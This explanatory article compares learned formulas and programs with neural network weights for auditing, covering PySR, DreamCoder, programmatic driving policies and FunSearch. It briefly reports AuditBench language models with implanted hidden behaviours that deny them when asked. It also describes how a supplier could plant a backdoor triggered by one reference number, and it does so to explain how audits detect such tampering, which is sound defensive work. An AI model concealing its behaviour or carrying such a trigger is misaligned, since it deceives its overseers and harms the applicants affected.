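# Learned formulas and programs as auditable alternatives to neural network weights

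## What is being compared, and what counts as hidden behavior?

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as the figures on a loan application, and returns an output, such as "approve" or "refuse". In a neural network, the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) determine what the function computes, and a network may have a handful of them or many billions. Other methods produce something closer to what a person would write. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data, and learns both its form and its constants. Program synthesis searches for a program that matches given examples, scores well on a given measure or meets a written requirement. Both often search in a language that permits only chosen operations, such as arithmetic without loops.

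The hope is that people can check a formula or program by reading it and catch behavior they would miss in a table of weights. Whether they can depends on what the model looks like, who might have tampered with it, and what counts as checking.

### One loan rule, written three ways

Take a lender that looks at two numbers, yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars. The first 20 of debt cost the applicant nothing, each further thousand takes off two points, and a loan requires 30 points. As a formula:

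score = income − 2 × max(0, debt − 20); approve if score ≥ 30

As a five-line program:

```
def approve(income, debt):
    excess = max(0, debt - 20)
    score = income - 2 * excess
    if score >= 30: return True
    return False
```

And as a small neural network with two hidden units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds an offset and replaces a negative result with zero:

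```
hidden weights   [0.5, 0]  [0, 0.25]
hidden offsets   0, -5
output weights   2, -8
output offset    -30        (approve if the output is 0 or more)
```

An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 25 scores 50 − 10 = 40 under the formula. In the network, the hidden units give 25 and 1.25, and the output is 50 − 10 − 30 = 10, which is again a yes. The three versions agree on every applicant. This network has only nine numbers, so a patient person can multiply out the weights and recover the formula. Nobody does this by hand for a network with thousands of weights and without the zeros that simplify the work here.

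Now suppose the form has a third field, a 64-bit reference number, and someone adds a line at the top of the program that approves any application numbered 7316402158934417205. To do the same, the formula needs one extra term that is very large at that value and zero elsewhere. The network needs three more hidden units, with weights chosen so that (in exact arithmetic) their outputs cancel at every whole number but one. Every other applicant gets the same decision as before. The new line is easy to spot in the program, whereas the change to the network only adds a few numbers to the many already there. This is the intuition in favor of programs, though a five-line example makes it look stronger than it is.

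### Where hidden behavior comes from

Hidden behavior is something a model does on some inputs that users would object to but that ordinary use and testing do not show. The trigger is the input or condition that sets it off. Here it is a single reference number, but triggers can be much broader. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviors, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or a habit of deferring to the user. Some of these behaviors are fairly overt, but they count as hidden because the models do not admit to them when asked.

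The reference-number trick is a planted behavior, meaning one that the model's supplier put there. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that buys a loan classifier from an untrustworthy supplier. The bank can easily check accuracy on applications it has held back, but such spot checks miss rare inputs. The supplier keeps a method for altering any application very slightly, say in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. The supplier then sells this service to applicants. The paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions and for some kinds of network, even a bank with all the weights and training data has no feasible way to tell a tampered model from a clean one.

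Learning can also produce hidden behavior that nobody intended. The standard example, which Lipton (2016) retells in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their risk.

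Some cases are ordinary bugs. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025) found that the credit bureau Equifax had sent lenders inaccurate credit scores because of a coding error. The CFPB said Equifax had put "test code" into a live server that ran scoring models. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), an advocacy group, says the faulty code dates to March 2022 and affected hundreds of thousands of people.

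Any careful comparison of old and new scores should reveal a bug that shifts hundreds of thousands of them. The asthma rule is harder to catch by testing because it is correct on test data from the same hospitals, so testing appears to confirm it. A saboteur can choose a trigger to evade the auditor's tests and write the code to look harmless when the auditor reads it.

### Testing, proof and reading

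An audit is an attempt to find hidden behavior or to show its absence. Testing means running the model on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. A failed test proves that there is a fault, but a passed test shows only how the model behaves on that one input. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. His example, in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), is a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Testing all 2^54 pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years.

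Hardware has improved since, and at a billion tests a second, testing every input to Dijkstra's multiplier would take about 208 days. But each additional input bit doubles the work. If the trigger is a single 64-bit value, testing all of the roughly 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs at the same speed would take about 585 years, and a random sample of a billion inputs would have about one chance in 18 billion of including the trigger. An auditor with 7,000 machines running at that speed could finish in a month, but a real application form with a name, an address and an amount runs to hundreds of bits. The tester also has to recognize a wrong answer, and a wrongful approval looks like any other until somebody works out what the decision should have been.

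Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly show that a mechanism is correct while treating it as a black box, and that the only hope is to use its internal structure. This is the deeper reason to care about a model's form, since an auditor may be able to establish more about one model than about another that behaves identically.

A proof can cover all inputs at once by using the program's structure. In one of Dijkstra's small examples, two variables satisfy 0 ≤ r < d. A program halves d and then, if d ≤ r, subtracts d from r. After the halving, r is less than 2d. If d ≤ r, the subtraction therefore brings r back into the range 0 ≤ r < d. If d > r, r is already in that range. This shows, without running the program, that the relation still holds at the end for all starting values that satisfy it.

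A proof shows that a program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. Suppose the lender specifies that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. This is easy to prove for the loan program, since income raises the score one for one and does not affect the excess debt. But the sabotaged version also meets this specification, because the special reference number wins approval at any income. If the lender had instead specified that nobody with fewer than 30 points gets a loan, the proof would fail at the added line. Trying to prove a program correct therefore exposes hidden behavior only if that behavior violates a property someone thought to specify. How much of the proof a machine can do depends on the language the program is written in.

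Reading can reveal hidden behavior without an input that happens to trigger it or a specification to check against. Someone reading the sabotaged program can notice the odd line without knowing to look for it, and a doctor who sees "asthma lowers risk" written out may well object. But the result is a judgment that depends on the reader's attention, and programmers have held contests to write malicious code that looks innocent.

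### The case for models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known argument for readable models. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin 2018, published in a journal in 2019) objects to the common practice of training a black box and then fitting a simpler model to explain it. She argues that the explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, it would equal the original and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Even an explanation that agrees far more often than that can miss hidden behavior set off by a rare trigger.

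A model that closely matches another model's outputs can also mislead people about the reasons for them. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. A model that is interpretable from the start avoids this dispute because people can read the same model that produces the scores.

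Rudin calls it a myth that readable models predict less well, at least for structured data with meaningful features. One of her examples is a learned list of three rules, which predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors. COMPAS is a somewhat weak baseline, though, because experts designed it by hand and did not optimize it with a learning algorithm.

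Credit scoring is a harder test that resembles the toy rule above. In 2018 the scoring company FICO released loan data with 23 features and challenged researchers to explain models of default. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) responded to the challenge with an additive model that was readable as a whole. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a test accuracy of 73.8% for this kind of model, 73.1% for logistic regression and 72.2% for an eight-layer neural network. These results are best treated as ties, because accuracy has a spread of about two points across test sets. A decision tree with only seven leaves reached about 72%.

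Rudin explains this with the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. When outcomes are noisy, no model can get close to perfect, and a large set of models scores near the best achievable. If simple functions can approximate complicated ones reasonably closely, a set that large will probably contain some simple ones. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) limits this argument to noisy problems, mostly with tabular data. In vision and language, where the right answer is seldom a matter of chance, very complex neural networks dominate. The argument therefore applies to loan and bail decisions but not to the language models in AuditBench.

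The Rashomon effect also creates a problem for auditors, because a good test score does not show which of many possible models a supplier has delivered. On the FICO data, the logistic regression and the additive model are about equally accurate, but scrambling one measure of revolving debt raised the loss of the logistic regression by 23% and left that of the additive model unchanged. A supplier with bad intentions can therefore choose among many models with similar test scores.

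That simple models are "easier to verify, easier to debug", as Rudin and colleagues put it, is a separate claim, and the accuracy figures do not support it. The support comes mostly from experience. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, Rudin found that the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while being able to interpret the results and rework the data brought significant gains and exposed false assumptions. She also cites a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", a mark of the equipment and not of the patient's illness, and she holds that an interpretable model would have made the problem impossible to miss. This seems plausible to me-

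re intuition, but in neither case was anyone trying to keep the flaw out of sight.

### What "interpretable" can mean

Two years before Rudin's paper, Lipton warned that "interpretable" can refer to several properties that need not occur together. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation in reasonable time, given the input and the parameters. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure, for example whether it provably converges to a unique solution. Explanations made after the fact are a separate category and may reveal little about how the model works.

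The loan program is both simulatable and decomposable. If its variables were renamed x1 to x4, it would still be simulatable but would lose most of its decomposability. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a large enough example of any of them may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

He also notes that the difficulty of simulating a model can be measured by its total size or by the work needed for a single prediction. These can differ greatly in a decision tree, which may have thousands of nodes while any one applicant passes through ten. For an audit, total size is the relevant measure, because a trigger can be on a branch that no ordinary applicant reaches. Algorithmic transparency is also useful, because if honest training on given data must lead to one particular model, an auditor can repeat the training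 and compare the result with what the supplier delivered.

Learned formulas are meant mainly to be simulatable. Billa (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, classes symbolic regression as simulatable because it looks for compact expressions that people can inspect directly. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) places it among the "white-box" methods but says that an interpretable result is not guaranteed. *No silver bullet*, a reply to the case for interpretable models, argues that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition and that even models labeled interpretable need explaining.

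The available experiments suggest that a model must be quite small before people can simulate it. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), 1,000 people worked through models by hand. They did better with decision trees and logistic regression than with neural networks, but they became slower and less accurate as the number of operations grew. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports that participants in a study of models that estimate property values could simulate a linear model with two features but failed with eight.

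That study comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Wortman Vaughan, 2018), whose experiments had 3,800 participants in total. The finding that most weakens the case for readable models comes from showing participants models that behaved identically, some with their workings visible and some without. Participants who could see the workings were worse at noticing and correcting for the model's sizable errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

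## How does symbolic regression learn a formula?

If people can follow only small models, the learning method has to keep its models small. Symbolic regression does this by weighing the number of parts in each formula against the formula's error. The user supplies a table of numbers with one column to predict, and a list of permitted operators such as addition and multiplication. Unlike in ordinary regression, the user does not have to specify the formula's form, such as a straight line.

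### Formulas as trees

The software usually stores a formula as an expression tree. Each operator sits above the things it acts on, and the variables and constants sit at the ends of the branches. The loan rule, income − 2 × max(0, debt − 20), looks like this:

```
−
├─ income
└─ ×
   ├─ 2
   └─ max
      ├─ 0
      └─ −
         ├─ debt
         └─ 20
```

The tree has four operators, two variables and three constants. That makes nine nodes, and nine is the formula's complexity under the usual count.

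The operator set limits what a formula can express. With only +, − and ×, no formula can bend sharply at a debt of 20, so the search would have to approximate the bend with a curve. If max is added as a fourth operator and each leaf can be a constant or one of two variables, there are about 870,000 possible nine-node trees, even before choosing values for the constants. With the 23 features of the FICO loan data, there are about 29 billion. Many of these trees are equivalent, as a + b and b + a are, but removing duplicates doesn't change how the number grows. Morales and Sheppard (2025), in *Decomposable Neuro Symbolic Regression*, note that symbolic regression is NP-hard, which in practice rules out trying every formula once formulas get long.

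### Trading error against complexity

Suppose the lender's staff know that debt costs points but have lost the rule. They have eight old records, in which clerks sometimes wrote a figure one point too high or too low:

| Debt | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points taken off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 21 | 29 | 41 |

A search using the four operators above might return these three formulas. Each formula's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the recorded values.

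| Formula | Nodes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.023 × debt × debt | 5 | 20.5 |
| 2.08 × max(0, debt − 20.5) | 7 | 0.40 |
| 2 × max(0, debt − 20.17) + 0.27 × max(0, debt − 35) | 15 | 0.33 |

The second formula has two more nodes than the first and about one-fiftieth of the error. The third adds eight more nodes but reduces the error by only a sixth. Most users would correctly stop at the second. The third includes a surcharge on debts above 35 that the lender never had, and it has a lower error only because it fits the clerks' mistakes. The true rule, 2 × max(0, debt − 20), has an error of 0.50 on these records, which is higher than that of both the second and third formulas.

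In practice, the user doesn't know the true rule, so they look for the point where adding nodes no longer improves accuracy much. The main output of many symbolic regression programs is the Pareto front, a list of the most accurate formulas found at each complexity. One such program, PySR, returns candidate formulas, and the user decides how much complexity to accept. *Machine Learning-Based Analytical Expressions for Gray-Body Factors*, a 2025 physics paper that uses PySR, notes that the program does not deterministically arrive at one best equation.

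### How PySR searches

PySR is an open-source evolutionary search program that Miles Cranmer first released in 2020 and described in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023). It keeps a population of formulas, copies the better ones with random changes and discards others. With the default settings in Cranmer's paper, it starts with 40 separate populations of 1,000 random formulas, each with three nodes, such as 3.2 + debt.

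To choose a formula to copy, PySR draws 12 at random from one population and ranks them. It picks the best with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it removes that formula from the draw and gives the next best the same chance, so it occasionally copies weaker formulas.

PySR then makes one random change to a copy of the winner. It may alter a constant, swap one operator for another, add a node, cut off a branch or replace the formula altogether. For example, putting max(0, …) around the straight line 1.2 × debt − 14.5 gives a seven-node formula and lowers the error on the eight records from 35.3 to 25.4. About one step in a hundred is instead a crossover, in which two winners exchange branches.

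PySR can also accept a change that increases the error, though larger increases are less likely to be accepted. Leaving aside an adjustment for complexity, the probability is exp(−increase in error / 0.1T), where T is a "temperature" that falls from 1 to 0 during the round. A change that adds 0.1 to the error is therefore accepted 37% of the time at the start and about once in 22,000 tries when T has fallen to 0.1. Early in the round, this lets the search move away from a formula that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. The new formula replaces the oldest member of the population instead of the worst, which also keeps one early success from taking over.

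After 300,000 such steps, PySR simplifies every formula algebraically and fits its constants with a standard numerical optimizer. In the example, fitting can turn the bent line into max(0, 2.08 × debt − 42.6), an equivalent form of the second formula in the table, and the error drops from 25.4 to 0.40. Random changes alone would take a long time to find those two constants. PySR waits to simplify because a useless formula can be a step toward a useful one. In Cranmer's example, x × x − x × x equals zero, but one more change turns it into x × x − x × y.

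Finally, a few formulas migrate. Each formula in a population has a 5% chance of being replaced by one from the overall list of best formulas, and another 5% chance of being replaced by a good one from a different population. Then the next round begins.

When ranking candidates, PySR multiplies each formula's error by a penalty that grows with the number of formulas of the same complexity it has recently seen. This keeps short and long formulas about equally common, so the search does not steadily push toward short ones. That matters for auditing because brevity is instead considered at the end, when the user picks a formula from the front.

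### Symmetry, units and language models

AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, first tries to break the problem into smaller ones. As Morales and Sheppard describe it, the method trains a neural network on the data and uses it to test for properties such as symmetry and separability. In the loan rule, one more unit of income has the same effect at every level of debt, so a method that detects this can look for a formula in income and a formula in debt separately, then add them. Units narrow the search further, because a formula can add income to debt, which is also in dollars, but not to age. AI Feynman then searches the remaining small problems by brute force. This approach suits physics, where symmetries are common and units are known, much better than it suits a table of survey answers. Cranmer's comparison of tools also marks AI Feynman as unable to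 handle arbitrary real constants.

Language models add knowledge that is not in the table. In LLM-SR, a language model writes candidate formulas as short Python functions, and a search keeps those that fit. LaSR has the model describe in words what successful formulas have in common, and uses the descriptions to guide an evolutionary search built on PySR. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) uses the model only to plan the search, while PySR still builds the formulas and fits the constants. On the AI Feynman equations, 95.8% of this system's predictions on test data fell within 10% of the right value, compared with 92.2% for PySR alone and 89.2% for LLM-SR, but the spread between runs was several times larger than these gaps. The difference in token use was clearer, with LLM-SR using about 24 times as many tokens as this system. In all of these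 systems the finished formula runs without the language model, so an auditor needs to read only the formula.

### How often the search finds the right formula

Prediction is a different test from recovery, which means finding the formula that generated the data or an equivalent one. A formula can predict well on the available data and still be wrong, as the third candidate for the debt rule was.

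William La Cava and colleagues introduced SRBench, the field's standard benchmark, in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021). They compared 14 symbolic regression methods and 7 other machine-learning methods on 252 problems. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) counts 130 of these problems with a known formula and 122 without. No method was best on both accuracy and model size. Operon gave significantly more accurate models and FEAT gave significantly smaller ones, according to passages that Langdon quotes in a bibliography of the field.

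Symbolic regression can recover nearly all short formulas from clean data. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) tested PySR on 40 equations from the Feynman physics lectures. PySR recovered 96.5% of them with 5 data points per input variable and all of them with 80. UDFS, which searches small formulas systematically, recovered all 40 at every sample size. But on the full Feynman set, the recovery rate of every method plotted in the paper falls as the formulas get longer.

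Kahlmeyer and colleagues also define recovery more loosely than an auditor would want. Deciding whether two formulas are equivalent is impossible in general, so they compare them at 1,000 random points and accept a match up to a constant offset or factor. They found that this gave the same results as an algebraic check. The shortcut is sensible for formulas with nothing hidden in them, but a formula with an extra term that changes the output for only one rare input would count as a perfect recovery.

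Noise makes the task much harder. Cranmer ran six methods five times on each of nine laws that scientists first found empirically, using historical measurements where possible. Hubble's law is a simple formula, in which a galaxy's speed is proportional to its distance. Yet on Hubble's scattered measurements from 1929, four of the methods never found it, one found it once, and only PySR found it in all five runs. PySR recovered seven of the nine laws every time but never recovered Planck's law or the Rydberg formula. SR-Transformer, a neural network pretrained on billions of artificial formulas, recovered none. Cranmer wrote PySR and judged the results by eye, counting a run as a success if the law appeared anywhere on the front, so these figures probably overstate PySR's performance.

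Imai Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results in *Call for Action*, where they updated SRBench with 25 methods, 24 datasets and 30 runs per dataset. Half of the datasets came from physical laws and empirical relationships, many of them the same as in Cranmer's earlier test. Only one method recovered any of the first-principles equations, and it recovered only Leavitt's law, which relates the brightness of certain stars to the logarithm of their period. Each run had one processor core, compared with eight in Cranmer's test, and the group first rescaled all data, which adds constants to formulas that are simple in their original units. These differences probably explain part of the gap between seven laws and one.

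Kepler's third law says that the square of a planet's period grows with the cube of its distance from the sun. Instead, the closest formula the methods found from Kepler's six data points was 1.98 × tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78, where a is the rescaled distance. Its fit is perfect to two decimals. But tanh levels off at 1, so the formula predicts that no planet, however distant, can have a period above a fixed limit. The formula is short and readable, but it is wrong everywhere outside the data. A physicist who read it would see the problem at once, which is an advantage of formulas, but a reader who doesn't know the physics would have no reason to object.

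Methods that use language models are also hard to test on textbook equations, because the model may have memorized them. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 239 problems designed to prevent this. Of these, 111 rearrange a known physics equation to solve for a different variable, which gives the answer an unfamiliar form. The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones, such as a new saturation term in a chemical reaction rate, and two experts checked that the resulting equations were scientifically plausible. The best system, LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini, got the form right in 31.5% of the rearranged problems and averaged about 13.5% across four sciences on the problems with invented terms. Without any data, the best language model still solved 7% of the rearranged problems, so some recall remained.

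These scores come from small language models from 2024, so they are weak evidence of what current models could do. Newer results are hard to compare with them. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports single-digit accuracy across methods on the same benchmark, but it uses a different judge and adds an instruction not to alter constants. *A-SR* (2026) cautions that rearranged equations can keep recognizable pieces, so the benchmark reduces but does not eliminate the risk that a model recalls an equation it has already seen.

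### Inputs that are out of reach

There is no agreed number of input variables at which these methods fail, because formula length, noise and the number of data points also matter. The tests provide less evidence for problems with many inputs. The physical laws in the 2025 SRBench have at most three inputs, and the benchmark's dataset with the most inputs has 50. Cranmer's comparison lists only three of its 12 approaches as suited to high-dimensional data, and PySR is not one of them. PySR handles such data by first fitting a different kind of model to select the most important variables, then searching for a formula that uses only those.

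This works for a loan table in which most columns hardly matter, but not for a photograph. Even a small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. There are about 10^18 nine-node trees for that many inputs, and each tree can refer to at most five pixels. No single pixel reliably indicates an ear or a wheel, so a formula that ignores most pixels loses what the picture shows. Text has a similar problem because a word's meaning depends on the words around it, and the number of those words varies. For such inputs, researchers use neural networks and at most fit formulas to parts of those networks.

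### What the preference for short formulas does for an auditor

Consider again the supplier who wants to approve one special reference number, K. With the four operators above, the extra term could be

1000 × max(0, 1 − (ref − K) × (ref − K))

which equals 1000 when the number matches and zero at every other whole number. Adding it takes the loan rule from 9 nodes to 23. A search on records that do not include this applicant gains nothing from the 14 extra nodes, so an honest run has no reason to produce them. An auditor who sees the whole front can ask why the supplier delivered a 23-node formula when a 9-node one fits as well.

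This requires the supplier to hand over the Pareto front or the data. With the data, the auditor can run the search again. Because the search is random, the second run may return a different formula, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong. But if the second run finds a much shorter formula with the same error, the supplier needs to explain why the original is longer.

Evolutionary searches tend to produce formulas that grow during the search and become harder to interpret, which Morales and Sheppard call "code bloat". For one set of supernova data, the formula that Imai Aldeia and colleagues list has 29 nodes and divides one expression full of sines by another. It fits the data almost perfectly, but a reader would probably struggle to tell which parts of it matter. Formulas are therefore easier to audit than neural network weights mainly when they are short.

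Preferring short formulas also doesn't filter out false rules that are short. "Asthma lowers the risk of death" takes very few nodes and reduces the error on the hospital's own records, so the search would keep it. The search can also leave out a real exception if it is rare. If one applicant in 100,000 gets an unexplained 40 points, omitting that from the formula adds only 0.016 to the average squared error, while the clerks' mistakes in the earlier example contributed 0.50. The omission is harmless if the formula itself makes the decisions, because no applicant then gets the extra points, but if the formula only describes another system, that system still gives them and an auditor can't tell from the formula.

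A formula's node count can understate its complexity. PySR lets users define their own operators, including ones that contain an if-then rule, and by default each use counts as one node, the same as a plus sign. An auditor therefore has to read those definitions as well as the formula. A constant also counts as one node, however many digits it has.

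## How are programs learned, and on which tasks do they match networks?

Unlike a formula, a program can repeat a step, store earlier inputs or build a list. This makes programs useful for more tasks, but it also means there are far more candidates to search. Researchers have several ways to narrow the search, and an auditor needs to know which were used to produce a program, because some leave much more room for unwanted code than others.

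### Trying every program, shortest first

Enumerative search tries all one-step programs, then all two-step programs, and so on until one fits the examples. For instance, a small language might have four operations on lists of numbers: sort (smallest first), reverse, double every number, and drop the first number. Each step of a program applies one of these operations. The user supplies one example, in which [3, 1, 2] should become [6, 4].

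There are 4 chains with one step, 16 with two, 64 with three and 256 with four. No chain shorter than four steps produces [6, 4], but "sort, drop, double, reverse" does, with the intermediate lists [1, 2, 3], [2, 3] and [4, 6]. In the worst case, the search runs all 340 programs to find it.

The search can also use the example to prune programs. "Sort, sort" gives the same list as "sort", so there is no point in extending both. If the search extends only one program for each distinct list, it extends 4 programs after the first round, 9 after the second and 14 after the third, and the total number of runs falls from 340 to 112. But two programs can give the same result on the example and different results on other inputs. "Drop, reverse" and "sort, reverse, drop" both turn [3, 1, 2] into [2, 1], but they give different answers for [1, 3, 2]. The search keeps the shorter program, which may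 be the wrong one. More examples make this mistake less likely.

As with formulas, removing duplicates only delays the point at which there are too many programs to test. With ten operations, there are about 111 million chains of up to eight steps and another billion with exactly nine. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) used plain enumeration as a baseline, running it for 24 hours per task and testing up to 400 million programs. That would cover every chain of up to eight steps in the ten-operation language, but less than a third of the nine-step ones.

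Enumeration is close to ideal for an auditor, but it can find only very small programs. If run honestly, it never returns a loan program with an extra line for one special reference number, because it finds the shorter program without that line first. Unlike PySR's search, it also uses no randomness, so an auditor who has the language, the examples and the search order can run it again and should get the same program.

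### DreamCoder and reusable subroutines

The number of candidate programs is roughly the number of likely choices at each step, raised to the power of the program's length. DreamCoder shortens programs by learning new subroutines, and it reduces the number of likely choices by training a neural network to predict which subroutines a task needs.

The system repeats three phases. In the "wake" phase, it searches for programs that solve a batch of tasks, trying candidates from most to least probable according to the network. In the "abstraction" phase, it rewrites the solutions in many equivalent ways to expose pieces they share. It adds a piece to its library if doing so reduces the combined length of the library and the rewritten solutions. In the "dreaming" phase, it trains the network on the tasks it has solved and on new ones it creates by running random programs built from the current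 library.

In one experiment, DreamCoder trained on half of a set of 218 list problems, with 15 examples each, and was tested on the other half. It built about 20 new routines on top of one another. It learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest number, used that to find the nth largest, and used that to sort. The final sorting program makes five calls and took less than ten minutes to find. The same program makes 32 calls when written in the original operations, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10^72 years.

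On text-editing tasks, such as turning "Alan Turing" into "A.T.", DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 problems from a 2017 competition before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes per problem. The competition's best entrant solved 82.4% with an hour and eight processors per problem, and DreamCoder reached 84.3% with the same time and processors. It also beat a neural network trained to write programs directly. But all the systems in these comparisons write programs, so the scores don't show how DreamCoder would compare with a network that produces the answers itself.

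The five-call sorting program reads almost like English, but only to someone who knows what the calls do, and the routine for the nth largest number is four layers deep in the library, so an auditor has to read the library too. The auditor needs to read it only once for all the programs that use it, but a fault in a shared routine affects every program that calls it.

### A program that drives a car

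Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by rewarding good results. The policy is usually a neural network. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) instead looked for a short program that could drive a simulated racing car. The program reads 29 sensors and sets the steering and acceleration.

A sketch, which is a grammar that defines the allowed programs, limited the search to if-then rules that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller, a standard engineering device, computes its output from the gap between a reading and its target, the sum of recent gaps, and the latest change in the reading. The search had to find the numbers in the program and the conditions for switching controllers.

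Searching directly for fast programs worked badly. On the harder of two tracks, it found no program that could finish a race within the twelve-hour limit. Verma and colleagues therefore trained a network first and used it as a teacher:

1. The network drives a lap, and the system records its action at every point.
2. The search lists short program templates and fits their constants to imitate those actions.
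3. The best program drives a lap, and the network supplies the action it would have taken at each point.
4. The search tries small changes to the program, keeps the version closest to the network's actions on all the data so far, and returns to step 3 until the reward stops improving.

Step 3 matters because the program gets into situations that the network never does, such as heading for a wall. Without this step, no program finished a lap.

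The resulting steering policy is one PID controller on a single line. The acceleration policy is one if-then rule with a PID controller in each branch. Together they use two of the 29 sensors, so a reader can quickly confirm that they can't react to a trigger in the other 27. The reader can also see that the acceleration policy sets a slightly higher target engine speed when the car is within 0.001 of the center line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Programs without any if-then rule were 0.04 seconds a lap slower on the easy track and about six seconds slower on the hard one.

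The network was faster on both training tracks, by 7 seconds on the easy one and 49 on the hard one, but it crashed on all four tracks it had not seen before, while the program finished every one. This looked like strong evidence that programs carry over better to new situations. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected a simpler explanation, that the program survived because it drove slowly, so they trained new networks with half the reward for speed.

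| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy training track | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| CG track 2 (new) | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 |
| Hard training track | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 (new) | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 |

The cautious networks were hard to train, and only 13 of 30 learned the easy track and 4 of 15 the hard one. But all four that learned the hard track also finished both of the new tracks used to test them, with better average times than the program. Of the 13 that learned the easy track, about 70% to 75% finished each of their new tracks. Most of the program's apparent advantage therefore came from its speed, not its form.

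Verma and colleagues also automatically proved two properties of their programs. One is that the acceleration command stays between about −54.5 and 53, which is of little use here because the simulator cuts off extreme values. Neither proof shows that the car stays on the road. They judged their network, which had three layers of 600 units, too large for the verification tools of the time.

### Language models that write the code

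In FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, a language model proposes the changes that older evolutionary searches make at random. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, describes how it works. A person writes a scoring function and a skeleton program with one function left to improve. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of this function, favoring high scores and short code, and puts them in a prompt in order of score. The language model writes a new version, and the system runs it and, if it is valid, stores it with its score. For the published results, the model wrote about a million versions.

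One task was to find a large cap set, a set of points in which no three lie on a line. Each point is a list of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2. The largest known set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. The function that generates it has about 30 lines and ranks the points by rules such as "multiply the score by 1.5 if the second digit equals the last". The researchers noticed a symmetry when they read the function, and wrote a cleaner construction by hand. On a related problem, they found a symmetry in the code and used it to narrow the search, which led to a better result.

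Nobody has to read the function to trust the 512 points, though. Any two points have exactly one third point that completes a line, so a computer can check all 130,816 pairs in moments. A loan program can't be checked this way because it has to decide about people who have not applied yet.

The bin-packing task is closer to that situation. The program must put each item into a bin before seeing the next. The usual rule, best fit, chooses the fullest bin that still has room for the item. On the largest test, with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the FunSearch program used 0.03% more. One of the published programs is seven lines long. It gives each bin a score of 1000, then subtracts the bin's free space times the gap the item would leave. For the best-fitting bin, it then multiplies the score by the item's size and subtracts the fourth power of the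 gap.

Suppose an item of size 20 can go into a bin with 30 units free or one with 60. The first scores 700 × 20 − 10,000 = 4,000 and the second −1,400, so the item goes into the tighter bin. If that bin has 32 units free instead of 30, its score drops to −8,416 and the item goes into the other one. The program avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will fill. But if someone measures the same sizes in hundreds, so that the item is 0.2 and the bins have 0.3 and 0.6 free, the scores are about 200 and 1,000, and the item goes into the emptier bin. The rule therefore depends on the unit of measurement, which a reader can miss even after following all seven lines.

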